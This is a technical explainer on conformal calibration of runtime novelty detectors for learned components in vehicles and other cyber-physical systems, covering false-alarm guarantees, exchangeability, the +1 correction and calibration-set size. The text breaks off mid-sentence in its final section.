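# Conformal calibration of runtime novelty detectors and their false-alarm guarantees

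## What is a runtime novelty detector, and what does a false-alarm guarantee promise?

A runtime novelty detector is a program that monitors the inputs to a learned component while a system is running and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the component's training data. The literature also calls these programs out-of-distribution detectors or anomaly detectors. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Many cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled physical systems such as cars, aircraft, robots and industrial plants, now contain learned components.

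A runtime novelty detector will sometimes raise an alarm over an ordinary input. Conformal calibration chooses the alarm threshold so that the probability of this mistake stays at or below a limit the engineer picks in advance. The method works whatever the shape of the data's distribution, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption causes much of the difficulty in using the method on a moving vehicle.

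### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and engineers measure its error on 100,000 images from dry roads. The result is good evidence about its error on other dry-road images, but weak evidence about its error in heavy rain. The network will usually still output a distance in heavy rain, with no sign that it is a guess. More generally, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) argue in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that a safety assessment at design time is incomplete because training and test data are necessarily incomplete and may under-represent safety-critical cases.

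Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a specified set, whereas testing checks only a sample. A typical certificate for an image classifier proves that the label stays the same for every image within a small pixel-by-pixel distance of a given photograph. Mud on the lens changes the image by much more than that, so the certificate, though still true, doesn't apply to the muddy image. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety methods for autonomous systems, lists the shift from training to deployment conditions as one cause of fragility in learned components. It recommends verifying systems both before deployment and during operation.

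During operation, a novelty detector checks whether the current input still resembles the data used to test the component, but not whether the component's output is correct.

### Score, threshold, action

The detector first computes a nonconformity score, a number that measures how strange an input looks compared with the training data. One simple score is the average distance from the input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

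An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it. Cai and Koutsoukos mention switching to a different control architecture or to human supervision. In a car, that might mean switching to a simpler controller that relies on radar and keeps a larger gap, or handing control to the driver. Detection and response have to keep up with the control loop, so the detector can't use much more time or memory than the component it monitors.

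Most research goes into the score because it determines how well the detector separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed novel inputs.

### False alarms and missed detections

An input is normal if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and novel if it comes from a different one. The detector may or may not flag each kind of input, so there are four possible outcomes.

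| | Normal input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm | Correct detection |
| **No alarm** | Correct silence | Missed detection |

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated an automatic emergency braking system in which a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a controller uses that distance and the car's speed to stop the car comfortably. Rain can distort the images enough to cause a large error in the estimated distance, which can lead to a collision. In this system, a missed detection means that rain has made the images unlike the training data but no alarm sounds, so the controller keeps braking based on the wrong distance.

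The harm a false alarm does depends on the action it triggers. The alarm concerns the camera image, and there may be no obstacle, so if the fallback is to brake hard, the car may stop on a clear road with another car close behind. If the fallback is to switch off automatic braking and warn the driver, each false alarm removes the protection for a while, and a driver who gets many baseless warnings will learn to ignore them. Cai and Koutsoukos note that an oversensitive detector can produce enough false alarms to interfere with the system's operation. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) says that false alarms cause alert fatigue and a loss of trust among operators of monitoring systems in general.

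With a fixed score, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. A false-alarm rate by itself is therefore easy to improve, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a rate of zero.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given a normal input, so it concerns only the left-hand column of the table. The rate must be stated per unit, such as per camera frame or per trajectory, which is one complete run of the system, such as a drive or a flight. A rate of 1% per trajectory means a false alarm in one normal drive out of a hundred. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 1% per frame means 720 false alarms an hour.

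The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that 100 frames in that hour are novel and the detector catches every one. It then raises about 820 alarms, and nearly nine in ten are false, even though the detector has exactly the 1% per-frame rate its designer asked for. Hennhöfer and colleagues treat this share, whose expected value statisticians call the false discovery rate, as a separate quantity that needs a further procedure to control.

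### How engineers set thresholds before conformal methods

The oldest way to set a detector's threshold is to look at some scores and pick a number. This is still common. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe practitioners who choose thresholds by intuition, by visual inspection, or by more elaborate procedures only loosely connected to error rates. They cannot say how often the detector will flag normal inputs until the system is in service. Laxhammar and Falkman similarly complained in 2012, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, that software for spotting suspicious ship movements had many parameters to tune and could have high false-alarm rates.

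Control engineers have a more principled method for conventional sensors. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next measurement from a model of the system, runs alongside the plant. The difference between the actual and the predicted measurements is the residual $r$, and the score is

$$q = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residual, so that a deviation counts for more in a measurement that normally varies little. If the noise is Gaussian, $q$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate comes straight from a formula. For two measurements and a rate of 5% per time step, it is about 6.

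If the noise is not Gaussian, the formula still returns a threshold, but the wrong one. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that the actual false-alarm rate can then be significantly higher than expected. For example, if the alarm for a single sensor is set at three standard deviations, Gaussian errors exceed that limit in 0.27% of readings. Errors from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, exceed it in 1.4%, about five times as often. An engineer who checked only the mean and variance would see no difference between the two distributions.

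*Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) sets the alarm threshold using a few moments of the score (its mean, its mean square and so on) and assumes nothing else about the score's distribution. Chebyshev-type inequalities limit how often any quantity with given moments can exceed a given value, whatever its distribution. Renganathan and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two measurements and a target false-alarm rate of 5% per time step. Under Gaussian noise, using the mean alone gave a threshold of 40 and no false alarms. Adding the second moment lowered the threshold to 10.8, with false alarms in 0.45% of time steps, and using four moments lowered it to 9.1, with false alarms in 1%. Under heavier-tailed Laplacian noise, the thresholds were between 16.5 and 39.8, and the false-alarm rate was again 1% or less.

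So the method met its false-alarm guarantee by a wide margin in every case, but the high threshold also makes it less sensitive. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of about 6 would have met the 5% target, so with a threshold of 40, suspicious scores between those two values raise no alarm. Renganathan and colleagues were concerned about attackers who tamper with sensor readings while keeping the score just below the threshold, and they showed that a higher threshold lets such an attacker push the system further from its proper state. The method also assumes that the moments are known. When engineers estimate them from data, sampling error affects the false-alarm rate, and the higher the moment, the more data they need to estimate it well.

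Conformal calibration does not need the moments either. The engineer sets aside a calibration set of $n$ normal examples that were not used in training and computes the score of each. The detector raises an alarm when a new score ranks high enough among those $n$ scores. Only the ranking matters, so a heavy tail does no harm. A calibration score of a million has the same effect as one of ten if both are larger than the new score.

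### Exchangeability and the conformal promise

Ranking a new score among old ones is informative only if the new example and the old ones are exchangeable. A collection of random quantities is exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

The cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable. The ace of spades, for example, is equally likely to be in any position. But the cards are not independent, because once the ace of spades has turned up, it can't turn up again. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than the more familiar assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, which always implies exchangeability.

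A record of daily temperatures is not exchangeable, because warm days tend to follow warm days and, in most places, January differs from July. Anyone could easily tell the real record from a shuffled copy. If the calibration set contained only temperatures from January to March, nearly every day in July would be hotter than 95% of the calibration days, even if the weather was normal for July.

With this definition, conformal calibration guarantees that if a new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the probability that the detector raises an alarm on it is at most $\varepsilon$, the alarm level chosen by the engineer. This holds for any input distribution and any nonconformity score. The probability is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new input. The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks.

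An alarm is evidence against exchangeability, but it leaves the cause open. Cai and Koutsoukos list three possibilities. The input may be novel, which is what the detector is meant to catch. It may be a rare but normal example, which makes the alarm a false one, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the rate of these. Or the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution, in which case the bound is no longer justified and $\varepsilon$ may no longer describe how often normal inputs cause alarms.

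### From conformal prediction to ship tracks

The idea comes from conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik first proposed in 1998 and which Vovk and Gammerman later developed with students and collaborators. It was originally designed to give predictions reliable error rates. A conformal classifier outputs a set of labels, rather than the single label an ordinary classifier gives, and the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses, say 95%. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and others, including Vovk and Gammerman, published an inductive version, which splits the data once into training and calibration parts so that the whole computation need not be repeated for every new example.

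Anomaly detection keeps the ranking but drops the labels. Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) took this step for maritime surveillance in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*, which introduced the term "conformal anomaly detection", according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection* (2024). They wanted to help human analysts spot unexpected stops, speeding and departures from the usual routes, which can point to smuggling, piracy or an approaching collision. Analysts who have to watch every ship suffer from overload and fatigue, so a detector that constantly raised alarms would not have helped them.

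*Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2011) presented a detector for whole trajectories with few parameters to tune. This early detector had to recompute the scores of all earlier examples whenever a new one arrived. The inductive conformal anomaly detector avoids this by fixing the calibration scores in advance. Laxhammar describes both versions in *Anomaly Detection*, a chapter in a book on conformal prediction, and *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) applied the inductive version to ships. Gammerman joined the maritime work as a co-author of *Anomaly Detection of Trajectories with Kernel Density Estimation by Conformal Prediction* (Smith, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2014).

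In the 2012 sub-trajectory detector, one example was one ship's entire track, so $\varepsilon$ bounded the probability of a false alarm per trajectory. Laxhammar and Falkman preserved this bound while a voyage was still in progress by using a score that could only rise as the track grew longer. Treating the voyages of different ships as exchangeable is an approximation, but a plausible one. When Cai and Koutsoukos applied the inductive method to self-driving cars in 2020, they computed a score for each camera input as it arrived. Successive frames from one drive are much further from exchangeable because each frame depends heavily on the ones before it.

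## How does conformal calibration turn a strangeness score into an alarm threshold?

Inductive conformal anomaly detection takes a few lines of code, and the proof of its false-alarm bound is nearly as short. The calculation is the same whether each example is a camera frame or a ship's whole voyage.

### The procedure

1. Split the normal examples at random into a proper training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
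2. Build the scoring rule $s$ from the proper training set alone. For a nearest-neighbour score this means storing the training examples, and for a neural network it means fitting the weights. The rule then stays fixed.
3. Compute the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the calibration examples, sort them and store them.
4. At runtime, compute the score $s_{\text{new}}$ of each new input and its conformal p-value,

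$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n+1}.$$

5. Raise an alarm if $p \le \varepsilon$.

The p-value is the share of examples, including the new input, that are at least as strange as the new input. A small value means few normal examples looked this strange.

Cai and Koutsoukos suggest using the data that trained the learned component as the proper training set and collecting more data afterwards for calibration. At runtime the detector has to store only the scores of the calibration examples. Finding a new score's rank in the sorted list takes almost no time, so nearly all the processing time goes into computing the score.

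The same rule can be written as a threshold on the raw score. Let $m$ be $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down to a whole number. The p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the new score is higher than the $m$-th largest calibration score. An engineer can therefore compute this threshold in advance instead of computing p-values on the vehicle. If $m$ is zero, no such score exists and the detector never raises an alarm.

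### An example with 19 calibration scores

Suppose 19 calibration images have these nearest-neighbour scores:

0.81, 0.94, 1.02, 1.07, 1.13, 1.18, 1.22, 1.29, 1.31, 1.38, 1.44, 1.52, 1.57, 1.66, 1.79, 1.93, 2.12, 2.48, 3.35.

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Alarm at ε = 0.05? | Alarm at ε = 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 6 | 7/20 = 0.35 | No | No |
| 2.20 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No | No |
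| 2.90 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 3.60 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $m$ is 1 and the threshold is the largest calibration score, 3.35. For $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $m$ is 2 and the threshold drops to 2.48. Scores of 3.60 and 40 both exceed every calibration score, so they get the same p-value, although the second is far stranger.

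With so few examples, the 5% threshold is the highest calibration score, so it depends on a single image. If a smear on the lens had pushed that score from 3.35 to 33.5, the threshold would be ten times as high and the detector would miss almost everything. The 10% threshold would still be 2.48.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose first that the $n$ calibration scores and the new score are all different. Let $R$ be the new score's rank among all $n+1$ scores, counting from the highest, so that $R = 1$ means the new input is the strangest. Then $p = R/(n+1)$, and the detector raises an alarm exactly when $R \le m$.

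If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too, because the same fixed rule produced all of them. The new score is then no more likely to come first than any of the others, and the same goes for every other position. Each of the $n+1$ positions has probability $1/(n+1)$, so

$$P(\text{alarm}) = P(R \le m) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

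*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the same expression for a detector that scores short windows of video or other sensor data, so the probability applies to each window.

Ties, which are common when software rounds or caps scores, need a slightly different argument. Suppose the alarm rule is applied to each of the $n+1$ examples, flagging an example if at most $m$ of the $n+1$ scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. This rule never flags more than $m$ examples, because every flagged example scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring flagged one, and at most $m$ examples can score that high. By exchangeability, the new input is as likely to be flagged as any other example, so its chance of being flagged is at most $m/(n+1)$, as before.

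Ties therefore never violate the bound, but they can make the detector raise far fewer alarms than the engineer intended. Suppose the score can't exceed 1, and three of the 19 calibration examples reach 1. A new input that also reaches 1 gets a p-value of 4/20, the smallest possible, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this detector can never raise an alarm.

In their 2012 detector, Laxhammar and Falkman broke ties at random by multiplying the number of tied scores by a random number between 0 and 1, then adding the result to the count of higher scores. The new score always ties with itself, so the random number affects every p-value. Random tie-breaking makes the false-alarm probability exactly $\varepsilon$, whereas the plain formula may give a lower one. But the same input can then raise an alarm on one occasion and not on another, which would be hard to explain to an accident investigator.

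### What the proof needs and what it ignores

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that every position is equally likely. If normal inputs in service tend to score higher than the calibration examples, the top positions become more likely than $1/(n+1)$ each and the bound can fail. The proper training set could consist of images from another country or from a simulator, and the bound would still hold as long as the calibration examples and the new input were exchangeable with each other, though the score would probably be worse at detecting novel inputs.

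The proof also requires one fixed rule for all $n+1$ scores, so the engineer must keep the calibration examples out of training. If the score is the distance to the nearest training image, a calibration image that is also in the training set scores zero. If every calibration image were in the training set, the threshold would be zero and nearly every new image would raise an alarm. Neural networks have a milder form of this problem because they usually fit their training data better than new data. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values*, warn that for this reason a threshold based on training scores will most likely be too low.

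Hennhöfer and colleagues list five anomaly detectors whose scoring function does not stay fixed after training, all in the widely used Python library PyOD. Conformal p-values computed from these detectors' scores are not valid.

The bound holds even if the score is useless for detecting novelty. A score that ignored the input and returned a random number would satisfy it, but would flag novel inputs just as rarely as normal ones. A more realistic mistake is to get the direction of the score wrong. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses scores for which low means strange, the reverse of the convention here, as do several common software libraries. Putting such a score into the formula above without changing its sign would produce a detector that flags the most ordinary inputs instead of the strangest. Its false-alarm probability would still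 be at most $\varepsilon$, so a test on normal data would not reveal the mistake.

The bound holds only on average over calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with an engineer's particular set may be higher or lower.

### How many calibration examples are enough?

The smallest p-value the formula can give is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. With 13 calibration examples, that is 1/14, or about 0.071. A detector with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ would then satisfy the false-alarm bound trivially, because it could never raise an alarm, however strange the input.

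To be able to raise an alarm at all, the detector needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1,$$

which is 19 examples for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Some papers, including those by Cai and Koutsoukos, Laxhammar and Falkman, and Kaur and colleagues, raise the alarm only if $p$ is strictly less than $\varepsilon$. The two rules differ only when $\varepsilon(n+1)$ is a whole number, but the engineer who calculates the minimum size exactly will hit that case. With 19 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the strict rule never raises an alarm.

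These minimums are easy to meet at a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame but hard at the rates a driver would tolerate. If a camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour, a rate of one false alarm an hour requires $\varepsilon = 1/72{,}000$ per frame and at least 71,999 calibration frames. An hour of video supplies that many, but frames from a single hour of driving are far from exchangeable with frames from other drives. If each calibration example is a whole trajectory, a rate of 1% requires at least 99 separate normal runs, which may be expensive for an aircraft or a robot.

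Above the minimum, adding examples does not always bring the false-alarm probability closer to $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the probability is exactly 5% with 19 examples, falls to 2.6% with 38, and jumps back to 5% with 39. With 38 examples, the threshold is higher than necessary, so the detector will miss some novel inputs that a lower threshold would catch. The jumps shrink as $n$ grows. With 1,000 examples, a size that Hennhöfer and Preisach report as sufficient for most applications, the probability is 4.995%.

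Fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reading the p-value off its tail avoids the minimum p-value, since the result can be arbitrarily small. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer this option in their software, but point out that it is no longer a conformal method and has no finite-sample guarantee. It assumes a shape for the tail beyond the highest calibration score, and ranks were used to avoid such assumptions.

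### The missing "plus one"

Some published detectors leave out the $+1$ in the formula. Cai and Koutsoukos define the p-value as $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses the same fraction. In both papers, the detector raises an alarm on a single input if this fraction is less than $\varepsilon$. The first paper gives $\varepsilon$ as an upper bound on the false-alarm probability, but without the $+1$ that probability can exceed $\varepsilon$.

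With $n = 127$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the fraction $k/127$ is below 0.05 when $k$ is between 0 and 6. Those are seven of the 128 equally likely positions, so the false-alarm probability is 7/128, or 5.5%. With the correction, $(k+1)/128$ is at most 0.05 only when $k$ is between 0 and 5, which lowers the probability to 6/128, or 4.7%.

An excess of half a percentage point rarely matters. Without the correction, the false-alarm probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ by less than $1/(n+1)$, which is negligible if $n$ is in the thousands and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The correction matters when the calibration set is small or $\varepsilon$ is tiny. With 127 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the uncorrected detector raises an alarm whenever the new score ranks first, which happens for 0.78% of normal inputs, nearly eight times the stated limit. With 13 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the corrected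 detector never raises an alarm, while the uncorrected one does so on 7.1% of normal inputs.

The extra one counts the new input as a member of its own comparison group. Laxhammar and Falkman's formula has no visible $+1$ because their $n$ already includes the new example and they count its score as tied with itself. Someone who copies such a formula but replaces the full data set with a separate calibration set could easily lose the correction.

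The same mistake occurs in permutation tests, which compare a result with the results from shuffled copies of the data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula needs no separate $+1$ if the original data count as one of the copies. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages omit the correction, making most published p-values from such tests too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles. Some are exactly zero, which would mean that the result could not have happened by chance.

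A p-value of zero can do more harm in a novelty detector than in a published table. Both detectors that use the uncorrected fraction pool many p-values by multiplying negative powers of them, and a negative power of zero is infinite. Unless the software guards against this, one score above the whole calibration set will raise the alarm, even though the detectors pool p-values to avoid reacting to single ones.

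### Full, split and cross-conformal versions

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples to train the score and fewer to calibrate it, and a smaller calibration set makes the p-values coarser. The two main ways to avoid the split both take more computing.

The full version, which Laxhammar and Falkman used in 2012, adds the new input to the old examples, scores each one against all the others, and ranks the new one. Because it treats every example the same way, the rank argument still holds and the bound is still $\varepsilon$, while all the data can be used for both training and calibration. But if the score came from a neural network, repeating this for every new input would mean training about 100,000 networks a second, given 5,000 examples and 20 frames a second. Laxhammar and Falkman used nearest-neighbour methods, which need no such training.

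Cross-conformal methods borrow from cross-validation. In *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk divided the data into $K$ equal parts, or folds, and trained $K$ models, each on all the data except one fold. For anomaly detection, let $s_{-k}$ be the score from the model that did not see fold $k$. The p-value compares each example with the new input under that model:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \#\{i \text{ in fold } k : s_{-k}(x_i) \ge s_{-k}(x_{\text{new}})\}}{N+1},$$

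where $N$ is the number of normal examples altogether. If every fold contains a single example, there are $N$ models and the method is called leave-one-out.

The proof no longer works, because each old example helped train all the models but one and the new input helped train none, so swapping the two would change the scores. Within a single fold, the comparison is still ordinary split-conformal and gives a valid p-value. The cross-conformal p-value is roughly the average of these $K$ values, and an average of valid p-values need not be valid. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, notes that the average has to be doubled to be safe. An engineer who wants a proven 5% limit on the false-alarm rate must therefore set $\varepsilon$ to 2.5%.

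The undoubled value usually works well in practice. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (2019) gives an intuitive reason: the more independent the folds' p-values are, the more their average tends towards the middle of the range. The average is then rarely very small, so false alarms become rarer. But this depends on the model and the data. For jackknife+, a leave-one-out method that puts intervals around numerical predictions, *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves that the error rate is at most twice the nominal level and finds that it is typically close to the nominal level. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) states that the factor of two cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*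 (2022) reports that the factor nearly disappears if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one example hardly changes its output.

Suppose a team has 40 normal test flights and counts each flight as one example.

| Version | Models trained in advance | Work per new flight | Flights per model | Smallest p-value | Proven false-alarm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 41 trainings | 40 | 1/41 = 2.4% | ε |
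| Split in half | 1 | 1 score | 20 | 1/21 = 4.8% | ε |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10 scores | 36 | 1/41 = 2.4% | 2ε |
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 40 scores | 39 | 1/41 = 2.4% | 2ε |

The cross-conformal versions make the most sense when examples are this scarce, but the detector has to keep all the models and run each of them on every new input. That is practical for a check after landing, but a car rarely has time to run ten networks on each camera frame.

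Hennhöfer and Preisach adapted five such methods to anomaly detection. On benchmark data, the methods were more sensitive overall than the split version, and the share of false alarms among all alarms stayed within its target. Some of their variants reduce runtime by scoring new inputs with a single model trained on all the data. Others keep every model and take the median of its scores for the new input. Neither approach makes quite the same comparison as the formula above, so the factor-of-two bound does not automatically apply, and the evidence for these variants is mainly experimental.

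Vovk's 2020 note keeps the full guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the data are exchangeable, so a large one is evidence against exchangeability. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, without the doubling that averaged p-values need. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) still counts this as an important advantage over cross-conformal p-values. However, to keep the false-alarm probability at or below 5% in general, the detector must raise an alarm only when the e-value reaches 20, and this rule often catches less than one based on p-values.

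The split version is usually the sensible choice for a detector that has to keep up with a control loop. It is also the simplest method in nonconform, a Python package that Hennhöfer and colleagues described in 2026, which includes cross-conformal and leave-one-out methods too. The package applies the $+1$ correction and converts scores so that higher always means stranger. With the split version, it can calibrate an already trained detector using only a fresh set of normal examples, whereas the other methods have to retrain the model.

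## How often will one deployed detector actually raise false alarms?

A deployed detector has only one calibration set, but its false-alarm bound holds on average over many possible sets. The detector's own false-alarm rate is fixed but unknown. The likely gap between that rate and ε is easiest to calculate if normal inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of real video.

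### How far one detector can stray from ε

Suppose many teams calibrate the same scoring rule at ε = 0.05, each on its own 99 normal images. Each team sets its threshold at its fifth-highest calibration score. A team that happened to photograph several odd scenes gets a higher threshold, and so fewer false alarms, than a team with an unusually plain sample.

For each calibration score $s_i$, let $u_i$ be the probability that a fresh normal input scores higher. If the scores are continuous, $u_i$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because 5% of normal inputs have scores in the top 5%, 10% in the top 10%, and so on. High scores have small values of $u_i$. A detector with its threshold at the $m$-th highest calibration score therefore has a true false-alarm rate equal to the $m$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. For that number to lie close to $x$, $m-1$ of the others must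 fall below $x$ and $n-m$ above it, which gives the density

$$f(x) = \frac{n!}{(m-1)!\,(n-m)!}\,x^{m-1}(1-x)^{n-m}.$$

This is the Beta$(m,\,n+1-m)$ distribution, where $m = \lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$ as before. Its mean is $m/(n+1)$, the average false-alarm probability that the rank argument gave, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(n+1-m)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

Bates and colleagues credit the result to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. It doesn't depend on the scoring rule or the distribution of the data, so an engineer can calculate the spread before collecting any images. For ε = 0.05, the figures per input are as follows.

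| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 38% | 14% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 44% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 48% | Under one in a million |

With more calibration data, a detector is very unlikely to exceed the stated false-alarm limit by much, but nearly half of all detectors still exceed it slightly. A team that can accept a false-alarm rate of 5.7% instead of 5% needs no more than 999 calibration examples.

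Small alarm levels need far more data. The standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate, as a fraction of its mean, is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. With 999 examples and ε = 0.001, $m$ is 1, and the true rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the target. Bates and colleagues warn that even with 1,600 examples, a detector set to 1% could quite possibly have a true rate above 1.5%. Under the Beta formula, the chance of this is about 3%.

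### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

An engineer can require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the detector's true false-alarm rate is at most ε. Bates and colleagues call this stronger guarantee calibration-conditional validity. It requires a higher threshold than the ordinary guarantee, which provides marginal validity.

The true rate exceeds ε exactly when fewer than $m$ of the numbers $u_i$ fall below ε. The count of those that do follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability ε. The engineer can therefore choose the largest $m$ for which

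$$P(\text{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon) \le m-1) \le \delta.$$

With 999 examples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this moves the threshold from the 50th-highest calibration score to the 41st. The average false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%, and nine calibration sets in ten give a detector whose false-alarm rate stays below 5%. With 99 examples, the threshold moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest, which reduces sensitivity much more. Such a detector needs at least 45 examples to raise any alarm, compared with 19 for the ordinary version.

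Vovk also gives a simpler method that runs the ordinary detector at level $\varepsilon - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For the same 999 examples, that level is 1.6%, so the simpler method gives up more than half of the permitted false-alarm rate.

Both recipes cover a single value of ε, chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one to get a guarantee that holds for every threshold at once. An engineer can then look at the scores before choosing a threshold, or pass the p-values on to a further test. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, their correction based on the Simes inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible one, 0.001, to 0.0046. The more familiar Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds about 0.04 to every p-value, so a detector set to 1% could never raise an alarm. Their preferred version finds the correction by simulation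 and combines the strengths of the Simes correction at very small p-values with those of a large-sample approximation elsewhere.

These corrections need independent data, whereas exchangeability was enough for the marginal guarantee.

### Day and night

A detector can meet its false-alarm limit on average and still exceed it in one kind of driving. Suppose that 90% of normal frames come from daytime and 10% from night, and that night images tend to score higher because the training set contained few of them. A detector might raise false alarms on 0.2% of day frames and 8.2% of night frames. The overall rate is 1%, but someone who drives only at night gets false alarms at more than eight times that rate. Neither collecting more data in the same proportions nor applying a calibration-conditional correction would help, since both concern the overall rate.

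Vovk's example of the same problem is a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. His remedy is to sort the examples into categories and rank each new input only against calibration examples from its own category. If $c_i$ is the category of example $i$, the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : c_i = c_{\text{new}} \text{ and } s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{\#\{i : c_i = c_{\text{new}}\} + 1}.$$

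The rank argument then applies within each category, so the false-alarm probability is at most ε by day and at most ε by night. These limits still hold if the mix of day and night driving changes, provided that night frames in service are exchangeable with the night frames in the calibration set.

The car has to detect which category it is in, perhaps with a clock or a light sensor, and the engineers have to fix the categories before they look at the calibration scores. Each category also needs its own calibration examples, at least 99 at ε = 0.01. Three light levels, three kinds of weather and two kinds of road make 18 categories, which need at least 1,782 examples in all. With only 99 examples per category, the true false-alarm rate in each has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, as large as the target.

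The repair also doesn't cover conditions that nobody named. Unlit country lanes may have a high false-alarm rate within the night category, and low sun on a wet road may have one within the day category. Splitting the categories ever more finely doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual input. Vovk proves that a conformal predictor with such a guarantee would usually have to give infinitely wide intervals for numerical predictions. The obstacle is simpler for a novelty detector. If its alarm probability had to stay below 1% on every possible image, whatever the distribution of normal images, it could not flag any image, including a novel one, more than 1% of the time. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists partial workarounds, such as requiring errors to balance out under various weightings of the inputs.

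### From frames to hours

At 20 frames a second, ε = 0.01 per frame gives 720 false alarms an hour, which is far too many for a driver. A rate of one false alarm in 100 hours, or 7.2 million frames, requires an ε of about 1.4 in 10 million. At that ε, the detector needs at least 7,199,999 calibration frames to be able to raise an alarm at all.

To calibrate for one false alarm per 100 hours, the engineers would need at least 100 hours of normal video, even if every frame counted as an independent draw. With 100 hours, the threshold would be the highest calibration score, and the true rate would again have a 14% chance of being more than double the target. To be 90% sure of meeting the target, they would need about 16.6 million frames, or 230 hours.

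The expected number of false alarms is the per-frame rate times the number of frames, even if the frames are not independent. Because neighbouring frames look alike, though, false alarms tend to come in bursts, and 720 of them might amount to a few long episodes. Calibrating on whole drives removes the need to convert from a per-frame rate, but each drive then counts as only one calibration example.

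### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false rises as novelty gets rarer. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are novel and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of them, that share is about

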